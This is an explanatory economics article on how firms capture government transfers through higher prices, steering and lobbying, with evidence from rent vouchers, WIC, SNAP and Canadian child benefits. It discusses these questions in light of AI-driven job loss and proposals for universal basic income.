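# How firms capture government transfer payments, and what AI could change in an economy without wages

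## What does it mean for a firm to capture a transfer payment?

Governments give people money to pay for education, food and rent, and to support them when they are out of work. Most of it soon passes to the firms they buy from, and a firm captures any part that it keeps as extra profit. Suppose a student receives a $5,000 government grant, and the college raises tuition by $3,000 because of the grant while teaching the same course at the same cost. The student is $2,000 better off and the college's owners are $3,000 better off, so the college has captured 60% of the grant.

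A transfer payment is money or a voucher that the state gives a person without receiving work or goods in return. Unemployment benefit and child allowances are examples. A teacher's salary is not a transfer, because the state gets teaching for it.

Transfers take four main forms, which differ in how much the recipient can decide. Recipients can spend cash on anything. In pilot programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area, which Google helped to fund, participants received roughly $1,300 a month for a year, according to Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). A restricted benefit can be spent on only one class of goods. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit, puts a monthly sum on a card that buys groceries but not soap or petrol. A voucher covers some or all of the price of one thing, such as a flat or a school place,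 up to a limit that the state sets. In the fourth form, the state pays a provider, such as a health insurer, instead of the recipient, who gets the cover.

### Capture and ordinary spending

A firm captures the part of a transfer that it gains without giving the recipient matching value. A grocer who sells food at a competitive price to people on benefits captures nothing, even if all the store's revenue comes from the state, because the customers get food worth the money and the grocer earns what any grocer would for the same work. Eli Tan, a New York Times reporter who followed people in the Bay Area pilots, told Marketplace that they took their children to a birthday party at an amusement park and ordered whatever they liked at a restaurant. The park and the restaurant received the money, but the families got what they wanted for it.

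Many supporters of income support want the money to reach firms. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, relays the futurist Martin Ford's argument that if jobs stop giving consumers purchasing power, something else must do so or demand will fail. We therefore learn very little from adding up how much transfer money firms receive. They will always receive nearly all of what people don't save, give away or use to pay off debts.

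Firms can capture a transfer through three channels:

- Price capture is capture through a higher price for the same good. Example: a landlord adds $50 to the rent when housing benefit goes up by $50, and repairs nothing.
- Steering is capture by getting recipients to buy things they would not choose if informed and unpressured. Example: a lender talks someone into a costly advance on a benefit that will arrive in three days anyway.
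- Political capture is capture by shaping a programme's rules through lobbying or public campaigns. Example: a drinks company lobbies to keep its sodas on the list of things that food benefits can buy.

Price capture is the easiest to measure because researchers can observe prices, though they still have to rule out other causes of a price increase, such as more expensive wheat or a better product. Steering is harder to measure because it depends on what a person would have chosen in other circumstances, which nobody can observe directly. If someone buys a lottery ticket knowing the odds, it would be paternalistic to call the seller's income capture, even if others dislike the choice. Better evidence of steering is that the seller hid a cost or pressured people who refused until they gave in, or that buyers change their minds once they know the facts.

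Lobbying becomes political capture when firms win a rule that benefits sellers without giving recipients anything of equal value. Grocers who campaign for larger food benefits, for example, raise their own sales but also help their customers buy food, so that campaign alone isn't capture.

### An economy without wages

Capture already matters to the tens of millions of people who receive transfers. It would matter to nearly everyone in a post-labor economy, where most people could no longer earn a living from work because machines did it more cheaply. An employer has little reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work. As machines get cheaper, the wage a person can ask for that work falls too, and it could drop below the cost of living even while some jobs remain.

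Nobody knows whether AI will take things that far. Customers may still want human nurses and waiters, and new occupations may appear, as they did after earlier waves of automation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sees a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, and calls such an outcome "undesirable and dangerous".

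The US labor market at the end of 2026 does not look post-labor. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and the share of people in work had barely changed since January (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job, and the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). If these were mostly workers who had given up, we would expect more people outside the labor force to want a job. In November, at least, that number fell by 547,000, to 5.5 million.

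The clearest signs of trouble are among young people trying to enter the workforce. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of US workers and finds no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. This was mostly because firms hired fewer of them, with little increase in dismissals. The gap narrows when the researchers control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI, so they present their results as descriptive rather than causal.

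Other studies also point to slow hiring, though there is less agreement about how much of it is due to AI. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people there take longer to find new jobs. But economists at the Richmond Fed, another regional branch of the US central bank, calculated that workers in highly exposed occupations account for at most about a third of the overall fall in the job-finding rate. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. The researchers who made the estimate warn that higher interest rates and the after-effects of pandemic-era hiring may explain part of the gap.

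Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not searching. This need not contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to get hired as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed.

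Layoff announcements are a weaker guide, since employers choose which reason to give. US employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, down 41% from the same months of 2025, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. More than half of that drop came from government, which had announced unusually deep cuts in 2025. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the 2026 cuts, or 21%, according to the Chinese-language summary in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is 160% more than in the same months of 2025, but less than 0.1% of a workforce of well over 150 million.

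### Who proposes income support because of AI

For now, the case for replacing wages rests on forecasts, and several of the people making it run AI companies. Amodei would start with better data and incentives to keep people employed. If AI "permanently drives down the demand for labor", he expects that a significant fraction of the labor force will need long-term income support. He names universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, as one option, and suggests funding it with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Anthropic's policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ties each measure to a level of unemployment. It proposes wider unemployment insurance in a scenario with 10% unemployment, and income replacement for a large share of the workforce if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels.

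Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was a well-known advocate of UBI but has become less enthusiastic about it. In 2026 he said that a fixed cash payment "does not get at what we're really going to need" (quoted by the Substack writer nicolleweeks). He now favours "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", where compute is the processing power that AI runs on. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 proposed paying dividends directly to citizens and creating safety nets that switch on automatically (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). AI companies would provide part of the starting money for the public wealth fund, Fortune (2026) reported. A dividend that a public fund pays to every citizen is still a transfer payment, and recipients will still have to spend it somewhere.

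Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wants larger payments. In an April 2026 post, he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI (The Washington Times, 2026).

Politicians have mostly asked for less, or been vaguer. President Trump said in June 2026 that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", but did not say in what form (Fortune, 2026). James Talarico, campaigning for a US Senate seat in Texas, promised an "AI dividend" that would give citizens a share of AI companies' profits. "We want our royalty checks," he told a crowd in Arlington (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*). Senator Ron Wyden's bill of October 2026, co-sponsored by Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren, would work within the existing system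 by letting unemployment benefits run for 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

Others would rather the state paid people to work. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues for using AI revenue to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would do something similar with a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Wages from such jobs would not be transfers, because the state would get work in return.

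The AI executives among the proposers also have a commercial stake. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes the former US labor secretary Robert Reich, who thinks that AI leaders may come to support redistribution once they see how much they need "a consuming public" with money to spend. Some of the companies calling for the payments would therefore be selling to the people who receive them, though this is not an argument against the proposals.

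### How much could sellers take?

If the forecasts come true and most households live on a monthly payment from the state, any seller could look up the payment's amount and date. Landlords could raise rents in the same month that the legislature raises the payment, and lenders could time their offers for the week before it arrives. A worker who faces a higher rent can take extra shifts or look for a better-paid job, but a recipient with no wage can only cut other spending or ask politicians for more. If politicians agree, sellers can raise prices again to capture the increase. Firms would have a strong reason to lobby, because most of their revenue would depend on the rules of a public programme. They would also have AI systems to help them set prices and persuade customers. On this view, UBI could end up subsidising sellers of necessities.

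The opposing view is that a seller cannot take a customer's money just by knowing how much the customer has. Employers also pay wages on regular dates, yet supermarkets do not absorb every pay rise, because a shop that overcharges loses customers to its competitors. Many retired people already live mainly on public pensions whose size and payment dates are publicly known. AI could increase competition by making it cheaper to start a rival firm and by giving buyers software that searches for the best offer. Machines cheap enough to replace most workers should also make most products cheap, so that a fixed payment buys more each year. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* summarises Musk's version of this argument, in which robots and AI expand output so much that everyone can afford the good life. Musk also predicts that the payments would cause no inflation,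 because output would grow faster than the money supply. Widerquist, a long-time writer on basic income, grants in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* that this is possible but calls it "wishful thinking".

Both sides could be right, because the worry is about the share of a transfer that sellers take and the hope is about what the rest will buy. Imagine a payment of $2,000 a month in a world where AI has halved the cost of everything. If sellers captured 30%, recipients would keep $1,400 of value, which would buy what $2,800 buys today. They would be richer than someone with $2,000 now, but would still lose $600 a month to sellers. This example optimistically assumes that all costs fall together. Machines can increase the supply of shirts and legal advice far more easily than the supply of land near the centre of a city, so landlords may raise rents by the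 amount that households save on other things.

No post-labor economy exists yet, so the best available evidence comes from existing government programmes. Student grants, food benefits, housing support, cash payments and public health insurance all fund purchases from private sellers, who often know the amounts and payment dates. Researchers can compare prices before and after a benefit changes, or compare firms that are allowed to accept it with similar firms that are not.

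The main limit of this record is that the programmes served a minority of the population, in economies where most people worked. It could therefore understate or overstate how much firms would capture if nearly everyone lived on a transfer payment. A supermarket that charges all its customers the same price has to keep wage earners shopping there, which also protects customers on benefits. That protection might weaken if nearly all its customers lived on the same payment. On the other hand, many of these programmes served people who were poor or new to what they were buying, and some sellers targeted them for that reason. A payment to everyone would also go to people who are hard to fool and quick to complain.

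## When does a transfer end up with the seller instead of the recipient?

Sellers gain most from a transfer when they cannot easily supply more of what recipients want to buy. Suppose a city gives every renter a $100 monthly rent voucher, and nobody can build new flats. Tenants bid against each other for the same homes until rents rise by $100 a month, and landlords end up with all the money. If builders can add flats at the same cost as the existing ones, a landlord who raises the rent loses tenants to new buildings, and renters keep nearly the whole voucher.

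Economists call this division of a subsidy's benefit between buyers and sellers its incidence, and they need two elasticities to predict it. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity they offer when the price rises by one percent. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases in response to the same price rise.

### A subsidy for one good

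Take a subsidy of s dollars on each unit of a good, such as $100 towards a $1,000 training course. If sellers respond by raising their price by x, buyers still save s − x. Sellers offer more because they earn more, and buyers want more because they pay less. Writing eS and eD for the elasticities of supply and demand, the two increases match when

eS × x = eD × (s − x), which gives x = s × eD / (eS + eD).

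If both elasticities are 0.5, the price rises by $50, and buyers and sellers split the $100 subsidy evenly. If the elasticity of supply is 4 instead, sellers gain only $11 per unit, because schools can quickly open new classes and competition for students keeps the price close to where it was.

This is the classic rule for taxes with the sign reversed. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) traces it to Fleeming Jenkin, who worked it out in the early 1870s. The rule is exact only for small subsidies. For a large one, economists average the response over the whole range of the change. Jenkin also showed that the split is the same whoever receives the money first. If the state paid the school instead of the student, the school's price to students would fall until each side had the same share as before.

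Some people need a good so badly that they would buy the same amount at any price. The formula implies that these buyers keep the entire subsidy as long as sellers compete. They don't buy more when the good gets cheaper, so there is no extra demand to push the price up. If they have only one seller to buy from, they can lose the subsidy to that seller.

### Cash

Recipients can spend cash on anything, so only part of it reaches any one market. How much depends on the income elasticity of demand, the percentage by which people buy more of a good when their income rises by one percent. Suppose all incomes in a city rise by 10% and the income elasticity of housing demand is 0.7. At the old rents, people would want 7% more housing. Rents rise until supply and demand match again, which takes an increase of

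(rise in income × income elasticity) / (eS + eD).

With eD at 0.7 and eS at 0.3, rents rise by 7%. If households spend 30% of their income on rent, that costs them 2.1% of income, so landlords take about 21% of a transfer worth 10% of income. If eS is 4.3, rents rise by only 1.4% and landlords take about 4%. In dollars, for a household that has $2,000 a month, pays $600 of it in rent and receives a transfer of $200:

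| Housing supply | Rise in rent for the same home | Extra housing the household buys | Extra spending on housing | Landlord's gain from the higher rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to respond (eS = 0.3) | 7% | 2.1% | $55 | $42 |
| Quick to respond (eS = 4.3) | 1.4% | 6% | $45 | $8 |

A household spends a similar part of the transfer on housing whether builders respond quickly or slowly. But where they respond quickly, most of that money pays for a larger or better home, which is ordinary spending. Supply usually responds more over time because a block of flats takes years to plan and build, so landlords may capture more of a new payment in its first year than in its tenth.

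These figures assume that every renter gets the money. If only one renter in ten does, demand rises by a tenth as much, and rents go up by 0.7%, or $4.20 a month. Each recipient loses very little of the $200, but nine neighbours who received nothing also pay $4.20 more, so landlords still gain $42 for every $200 the state hands out. A researcher who compared recipients' rents with their neighbours' would miss this, because both rise by the same amount.

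The figures also depend on nobody's income falling. If the state pays for the transfer by taxing other renters in the same city, those renters will want less housing, which holds rents down.

### Food benefits that work like cash

Economic theory treats a food benefit as cash for most households. Suppose a family spends $600 a month on groceries and then gets $250 on a SNAP card. It can use the card for the first $250 of groceries and spend the money it saves on anything. Economists call this family inframarginal because it already spends more on food than the benefit is worth. *SNAP and Food Consumption* (2022) explains that in the standard model, which goes back to Southworth (1945), such a household buys somewhat more food and somewhat more of other things. The cash formula is therefore the right one for estimating what grocers gain. The restriction to food matters only for a family that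 would otherwise spend less than $250 on it.

Households don't treat SNAP benefits and cash as interchangeable. Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, used a grocery chain's records on nearly half a million households. They found that an extra dollar of benefits raised spending on eligible food by 50 to 60 cents, even among households that would have spent more than their benefits on food anyway, while an extra dollar of cash raised it by much less. These results fit a model of mental accounting, in which people keep a separate budget for food and put the benefit into it. Food sellers therefore get more new demand from SNAP than from the same amount of cash, though the effect on prices depends on how easily they can stock more food.

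### Sellers without competitors

Both formulas assume that many sellers compete and none can set the market price. A monopolist already charges more than its costs and sells less than it could. Suppose a town's only internet provider has 1,000 customers, charges each of them $20 a month, and spends $10 a month to supply each connection. Each $1 cut in the price would bring in another 100 customers. If the state then offers $2 a month towards each connection, the firm makes the most profit by raising its price to $21. Customers pay $19 of their own money, and 1,100 people sign up.

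The state spends $2,200 a month and the firm's profit rises by $2,100. About half of that increase is price capture, an extra dollar on each of 1,100 connections. The rest is the old $10 margin on 100 new customers, who think the service is worth what they pay. Customers gain $1,050 in total. Together, the two gains exceed the subsidy because the monopoly price had kept out people who valued a connection at far more than it costs to supply. If several providers could each supply connections at $10, competition would keep the price at $10 and customers would keep the entire subsidy.

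Weyl and Fabinger show that this pattern is general. A small subsidy raises a monopolist's profit by the full amount of the subsidy. Customers gain on top of that, by an amount that depends on the curvature of the demand curve as well as on the elasticities. Markets with a few competitors mostly fall between monopoly and perfect competition.

### When the payment ceiling becomes the price

Some programmes pay whatever the seller charges up to a limit, so the subsidy grows with the price. US housing vouchers, which helped 2.3 million low-income families in 2016, work this way. A tenant typically pays 30% of her income in rent and the government pays the rest, up to a rent ceiling. Suppose her share is $300, her flat rents for $950 and the ceiling is $1,100. If the landlord raises the rent to $1,100, she still pays $300, while the government's share rises from $650 to $800. Collinson and Ganong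 (2018), in *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?*, point out that a landlord in this position can raise the rent without worrying that the tenant will leave. The tenant loses nothing directly, but taxpayers bear the extra $150, and if the programme's budget is fixed, less money is left for families still waiting for a voucher.

Several things still limit how much landlords gain from a higher ceiling. A small share of voucher holders rent homes above the ceiling and pay all of the excess themselves. Housing officials also have to certify that each rent is reasonable, typically by comparing it with rents for similar homes. And tenants may use a higher ceiling to move somewhere better, in which case they get something for the extra money. Collinson and Ganong found that rents rose by a little under half of the increase in the ceiling.

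### When the seller knows each buyer's limit

A seller who has to charge everyone the same price cannot charge each buyer the most they would pay. Suppose an app costs nothing to supply and has ten potential users. Six would pay up to $30 and four would pay up to $15. With a single price, the developer earns the most, $180, by charging $30, which leaves four people without the app. If the developer knows what each person would pay, it charges six people $30 and four people $15, and earns $240. None of the ten is then better off than if the app did not exist.

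Less precise information can help buyers. Suppose the developer can tell only who is a student, and the students are the four people who would pay $15 and three of those who would pay $30. The most profitable price is now $15 for students and still $30 for everyone else. The developer earns $195, all ten people get the app, and three of the students save $15 each.

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) proved in *The Limits of Price Discrimination* that, depending on what a monopolist knows about its customers, any division of the gains from trade is possible as long as buyers do not lose by buying, the seller earns at least what it would earn with a single price, and the total does not exceed the most that trade could produce. So more data about recipients could leave them with none of these gains, or with more than they had before.

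A recipient with no other seller to turn to fares worst when the seller knows exactly the most they would pay. If a voucher raises that limit by $5 for each user, the developer can raise each price by $5 and capture all of it. But the developer could not work out those limits from the size of the voucher alone.

### Why competition may not stop steering

In all of these cases, buyers knew what they were paying for. Sellers can also profit from buyers' mistakes, and Akerlof and Shiller, in *Phishing for Phools* (2015), argue that free markets push them to do so. If customers have a weakness that nobody is exploiting, a firm can profit by exploiting it. The firm does not have to understand the weakness. Hernandez (2016), in *Are you being taken for a phool?*, describes how advertisers put different discount codes in two advertisements and keep running whichever one sells more. AI could make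 this trial and error much cheaper.

Firms that refuse to join in may lose business. Akerlof gave the example of credit-rating agencies in an interview with the IMF (2015). As finance became more competitive, an agency that gave a security a low rating risked losing the client, so agencies overrated mortgage-backed securities until the crash.

The standard reply is that a rival can profit by exposing the trick. The economist Carl Shapiro made this argument in 1995 about manufacturers that sell equipment cheaply and then overcharge for what customers need afterwards. A competitor could charge a little more for the equipment and less for everything else, and tell buyers that its total price is lower.

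Gabaix and Laibson explain why the rival may fail in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply. A hotel advertises it for $80 and makes up the other $20 on overpriced extras, such as parking and phone calls, which guests don't think about when they book. A competitor offers rooms for $100 with free extras and warns everybody about the first hotel's fees. Guests who hear the warning still book the $80 room, but they bring a mobile phone and take a taxi, which costs them perhaps $10 in inconvenience. Their total of $90 is still less than the competitor's $100, so the warning helps them save money but doesn't persuade them to switch hotels.

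In this model, hidden fees can persist if the share of unaware customers is larger than the cost of avoiding the fee divided by the fee. Here that is $10 / $20, or half. That many unaware customers is plausible in some markets. In a UK Treasury survey that Gabaix and Laibson cite, half the respondents had no idea what their own bank charged for common services. People learn, and pay fewer such bank fees the longer they have been customers, but new customers keep arriving and firms keep inventing new fees.

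If 60% of guests are unaware of the extras, competition pushes the room price down to $88. An unaware guest pays $108 in total, while an aware guest pays $88 and puts up with $10 of inconvenience, so the unaware guests subsidize the aware guests' rooms. Shapiro's reply is wrong about the fees disappearing, but competition still leaves the hotel with no profit. By the definition used here, the hotel captures nothing. If people on benefits were less likely than other customers to notice such fees, part of their benefit would go to better-informed shoppers.

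Sellers keep the money when they cannot hand it back through a lower up-front price. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) gives credit cards as an example. When a card already has no up-front fee, the issuer can't easily go lower, because paying people to sign up would attract customers who take the money and never use the card.

Suppose several firms give away a product that costs them $40 per customer and later collect a hidden fee of $60, a profit of $20. Whether anyone exposes the fee depends on what the product is worth:

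- If customers value it at $50, an honest firm could charge them $50 openly and earn $10 from each. With five equal firms, winning the whole market at $10 per customer beats keeping a fifth of it at $20, so one of them will expose the fee.
- If customers value it at only $30, no firm can sell it honestly without a loss. All of them keep quiet, however many there are.

So bad products can be more reliably profitable than good ones. A better alternative may even protect the bad product, because customers who learned about the fee would switch to the alternative instead of buying from the firm that told them. The standard reply works best where firms can freely cut the up-front price, or where many firms sell something that is worth more than it costs to make.

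Borrowers can lose even when lenders make no profit. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models people who underestimate how tempted they will be to delay a repayment. In a simplified version, a borrower owes $100 next month but may instead pay $142 the month after. She expects that, when the $100 is due, paying a dollar a month later will feel like paying 71 cents. The $142 would then feel like $101, so she plans to pay on time. When the time comes, paying a dollar a month later actually feels like paying 70 cents, so the $142 feels like $99 and she delays. She repays $42 more because she misjudged herself by one cent on the dollar.

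Competing lenders give this money back by lending more for the same advertised repayment. Credit then looks cheaper than it is, so people borrow too much and repay later than they would have chosen in advance. If lenders only break even, they have captured nothing, but a person who borrowed against next month's benefit would still be worse off.

Some economists think Akerlof and Shiller see manipulation in too many places. In *A Phool and His Money*, a review of their book, Tabarrok asks how anyone can tell which wants are genuine. He enjoys shops that tempt him to buy things he had not planned to. He also argues that most people use credit sensibly, and cites a study by Adair Morse which found that payday loans help people avoid foreclosure after a natural disaster. These objections are much weaker when applied to hidden fees.

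## How much of housing, food and cash support has gone to sellers through higher prices?

The highest estimate comes from rent vouchers in American cities. Susin (2002), in *Rent Vouchers and the Price of Low-Income Housing*, compared the 90 biggest US metropolitan areas and found that rents for low-income tenants rose faster between 1974 and 1993 where vouchers were more common. He calculated that vouchers had raised these rents by 16% on average. Poor households without vouchers, who were the majority, paid $8.2 billion more in rent as a result, while families with vouchers received a subsidy of $5.8 billion. Landlords' gain from unsubsidised tenants alone was therefore 141% of the subsidy.

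Under the formula for a subsidy on one good, sellers can gain at most 100% of the subsidy. For landlords to gain more, vouchers must have increased demand far more than an ordinary price cut would, perhaps because families who had been living with relatives could now rent their own flat. Builders must also have added few cheap homes. Both are possible, but cities with many vouchers may have differed in other ways that pushed up rents. A large social experiment in the 1970s found no significant effect of vouchers on market rents, so Susin's figure is probably too high.

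### Raising the ceiling on rent vouchers

Collinson and Ganong had a cleaner test. The US government bases its voucher ceilings on estimates of local rents, and by the early 2000s many of those estimates had drifted away from actual rents. In 2005 officials corrected them with census data, which raised the estimate for a two-bedroom flat by 22% in Rhode Island and lowered it by 11% in Greater Boston. Much of the change came from old measurement errors, so the researchers could compare places with large and small corrections without worrying much that their rents were already diverging. Over the next six years, each extra dollar in the ceiling raised voucher rents by 46 cents, but the measured quality of the homes and their neighbourhoods rose by only 5 cents' worth.

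The government did not spend the other 54 cents, because a ceiling only limits what it will pay. Of the money it spent, about 11% bought visible improvements and up to 89% went to landlords as price capture. These shares apply only to the added spending, not to the whole voucher, which still pays for a home the family might not otherwise afford.

Landlords might have made repairs that these data missed. To check, Collinson and Ganong studied an earlier reform that raised ceilings in 39 metropolitan areas in 2001, when the government was also surveying voucher holders about mould, broken heating and cockroaches. Rents rose by 47 cents for each dollar added to the ceiling, and the survey answers showed no significant improvement in the homes.

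The effect was smaller at 800,000 addresses where voucher holders lived throughout, with rents rising 15 cents for each extra dollar in the ceiling. One explanation is that officials, who must certify each rent as reasonable, can easily look up the flat's previous rent.

Setting rent ceilings locally did more for voucher tenants. In 2011, after a court settlement, Dallas replaced its single ceiling with one for each ZIP code, which raised the limit by up to 30% in expensive areas and lowered it by up to 20% in cheap ones. Landlords responded much as they had elsewhere, raising or lowering rents by 57 cents for each dollar change in the ceiling. But most voucher holders lived in cheap areas, so the savings there paid for higher rents in better ones.

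Families who moved chose neighbourhoods with less poverty and unemployment and much less violent crime than they would otherwise have chosen, judging by voucher holders in nearby Fort Worth, which kept a single ceiling. Their neighbourhoods scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on an index of neighbourhood quality, though up to a fifth of that gain may have come from counselling that the settlement also funded. The reform had no net cost to the government.

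### Shops that live on WIC vouchers

Some food programmes also pay whatever the seller charges, up to a limit. The Special Supplemental Nutrition Program for Women, Infants, and Children (WIC) gives mothers and small children vouchers for set quantities of particular foods, such as 16 ounces of wholewheat bread. The vouchers don't specify a price, so the shopper has no reason to care whether the loaf costs $3 or $5.

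Most shops that take WIC vouchers also serve people who spend their own money and will shop elsewhere if prices are too high. In the early 2000s, shops that stocked only WIC foods and accepted only WIC vouchers became more common in some states, according to *WIC Program* (2006), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. According to the government's explanation of a new rule in the Federal Register (2005), such shops charged more than other grocers because ordinary market forces did not govern their prices.

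Congress had already required states in 2004 to compare prices among similar shops and limit what they reimburse. Under the final rule, published in the Federal Register in 2009, shops that get more than half of their food sales from WIC may not cost the programme more than ordinary shops do.

These limits seem to have worked in Los Angeles. McLaughlin and Martinez (2021), in *Specialized Stores Serving Participants in USDA's Special Supplemental Nutrition Program*, report that specialised shops there gave participants more places to use their vouchers without raising the programme's food costs. Many states avoid the problem by not authorising such shops. In 2012, 13 state agencies authorised about 1,300 of them, according to a government article reposted by Perishable News. Most agencies still did not authorise them when McLaughlin, Saitone and Sexton (2019) studied the Los Angeles market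 in *The Economics of Food Vendors*.

Small general grocers can be expensive too. *Focusing on eligible products, not retailer markups* (Saitone, Sexton and Volpe, 2015) used purchase records from California and found that smaller stores charged significantly more for WIC foods. In its simulation, removing the least competitive and most expensive stores cut programme costs by 6.25%. A review by the USDA Economic Research Service found that some small stores made WIC foods easier to reach, so part of the higher price may pay for convenience rather than being capture.

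### SNAP and grocery prices

SNAP recipients have more reason to shop around because a higher price uses up more of their fixed monthly balance. They also bring a lot of new demand to grocery stores in particular, and grocers may respond by raising prices for everyone.

Leung and Seo (2022), in *How Do Government Transfer Payments Affect Retail Prices and Welfare?*, tested this with scanner data from more than 20,000 stores. They used changes in SNAP benefits that were unrelated to local economic conditions. These came from the standard allowance each state sets for household utility bills, which affects how much recipients get. In October 2008 New Hampshire raised its allowance by about 29% and Wyoming cut its own by 23%, although temperatures in the two states had followed nearly the same path. Recipients in the two states had been getting almost the same benefits, but New Hampshire's then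 received $10 a month more than Wyoming's.

Leung and Seo used such differences to estimate that a 1% increase in SNAP benefits per resident raises grocery prices by 0.08%. Federal increases in 2008 and 2009 each raised benefits by about 15%, which implies that each pushed prices up by about 1.2%. The effect was stronger in counties with more SNAP recipients and fewer competing grocers.

A small price rise can bring in a lot of money because it applies to everything in the store. SNAP shoppers account for about 17% of sales, so a 1% benefit increase is worth about 0.17% of sales. If prices go up by 0.08%, stores gain roughly 47 cents for each extra dollar of benefits. In Leung and Seo's fuller model, stores gain about 50 cents, of which other customers pay around 40 cents through higher prices. Recipients lose less, though the model implies that benefits would have to be 7% higher to give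 them the intended spending power on food.

The 50-cent estimate may be too high. The price effect appears only with controls for local economic conditions. There is a good reason for those controls, since the recession raised SNAP spending while holding down prices, which would hide the effect in a simple comparison. But Jaravel and Makioka, in separate studies of the same period, concluded that SNAP's expansion lowered prices, as retailers competed for the new customers with more variety and lower margins.

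Recent evidence from shops that joined SNAP also points to a smaller effect. Thousands of US stores, including many dollar stores and drugstores, began accepting SNAP between 2008 and 2012. *Welfare Implications of Increased Retailer Participation in SNAP* (Byrne, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that food sales at these stores rose by about 6% and the range of products by 4%. It found little evidence of higher prices and could rule out increases of more than 0.6%.

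These results are compatible with those of Leung and Seo, who also found no significant price effect at drugstores and general merchandise stores. National chains of this kind tend to charge the same prices everywhere, so a chain that raised its prices because some customers use SNAP would risk losing business in places where few do.

Grocers also do not seem to raise prices when SNAP benefits arrive. Nevada pays all its recipients on the first of the month, while Missouri spreads payments over 22 days. *Issuance and Incidence* (Goldin, Homonoff and Meckel, 2020) used such differences, along with changes in twelve states' schedules, to study prices at more than 10,000 grocery stores. Food sales were 5.6% higher in a week when a state paid out all its benefits than in a week when it paid none, and 19.2% higher in areas where many households qualified. Prices hardly moved, and the researchers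 could rule out average changes of more than 0.1%, or 0.2% at stores with many SNAP customers.

An earlier study had found prices about 3% higher in the first week of the month, but it covered only three stores from one chain and could not easily separate the effect of SNAP payments from that of other events at the start of the month, such as paydays. Goldin and colleagues also examined why grocers don't raise prices when benefits are paid. SNAP customers seem slightly more sensitive to prices than other shoppers, so a store gains little by charging more when more of them are shopping. These findings are consistent with Leung and Seo's, because a store could raise its prices permanently after a benefit increase and still charge the same throughout the month.

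We cannot tell from national totals whether US grocery prices would have risen faster without the 2026 SNAP cuts. FoodNavigator's *Grocery volume declines deepen as SNAP cuts reshape shopper behavior* (2026) reports that grocery volumes in May 2026 were 1.9% lower than a year earlier, after a fall of 0.1% in May 2025. Prices kept rising by 2% to 3% a year.

### Cash in places with few shops

The clearest evidence on competition comes from northern Canada, where many communities have no year-round road and only one or two grocery stores. The North West Company, the region's dominant retailer, told investors in 2016 that its largest customer groups got most of their income directly or indirectly from government. That year Canada replaced several child benefits with a larger one. *Give & Take?* (Daley, Li and Watson, 2024) uses data from 87 communities to study what happened to food prices.

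Prices rose more in communities that gained more from the reform. The annual cost of a standard food basket for a family of four rose by about C$260 on average, and by C$676 in communities with only one store. The researchers attribute this mostly to higher markups, because the effect remained when they controlled for the amount of food shipped. In communities with two stores, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The single-store communities were also poorer, so the same payment may have raised demand more there. With so few communities, the researchers could not fully separate this explanation from the lack of competition.

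Daley and colleagues express the loss in three ways, which give very different impressions:

- Higher food prices offset 24% of the average taxpayer's increase in child benefits, and 61% in single-store communities. This calculation assumes that the taxpayer is feeding a family of four, but spreads the new money over everyone who files a tax return, including people without children.
- For taxpayers who actually received child benefits, the loss was about 6%, or 15% in single-store communities.
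- Stores gained 4% to 4.5% of the total increase in benefits through higher food prices, or 6.5% to 9% in single-store communities.

The last measure is closest to capture as defined here, though it covers only subsidised food. It is far below Leung and Seo's 50% for SNAP, which is surprising because most American grocers face more competition than a lone store in the Arctic. Parents can spend a child benefit on clothes or fuel as well as food, which explains some of the gap. The unexplained part is another reason to be cautious about the SNAP figure.

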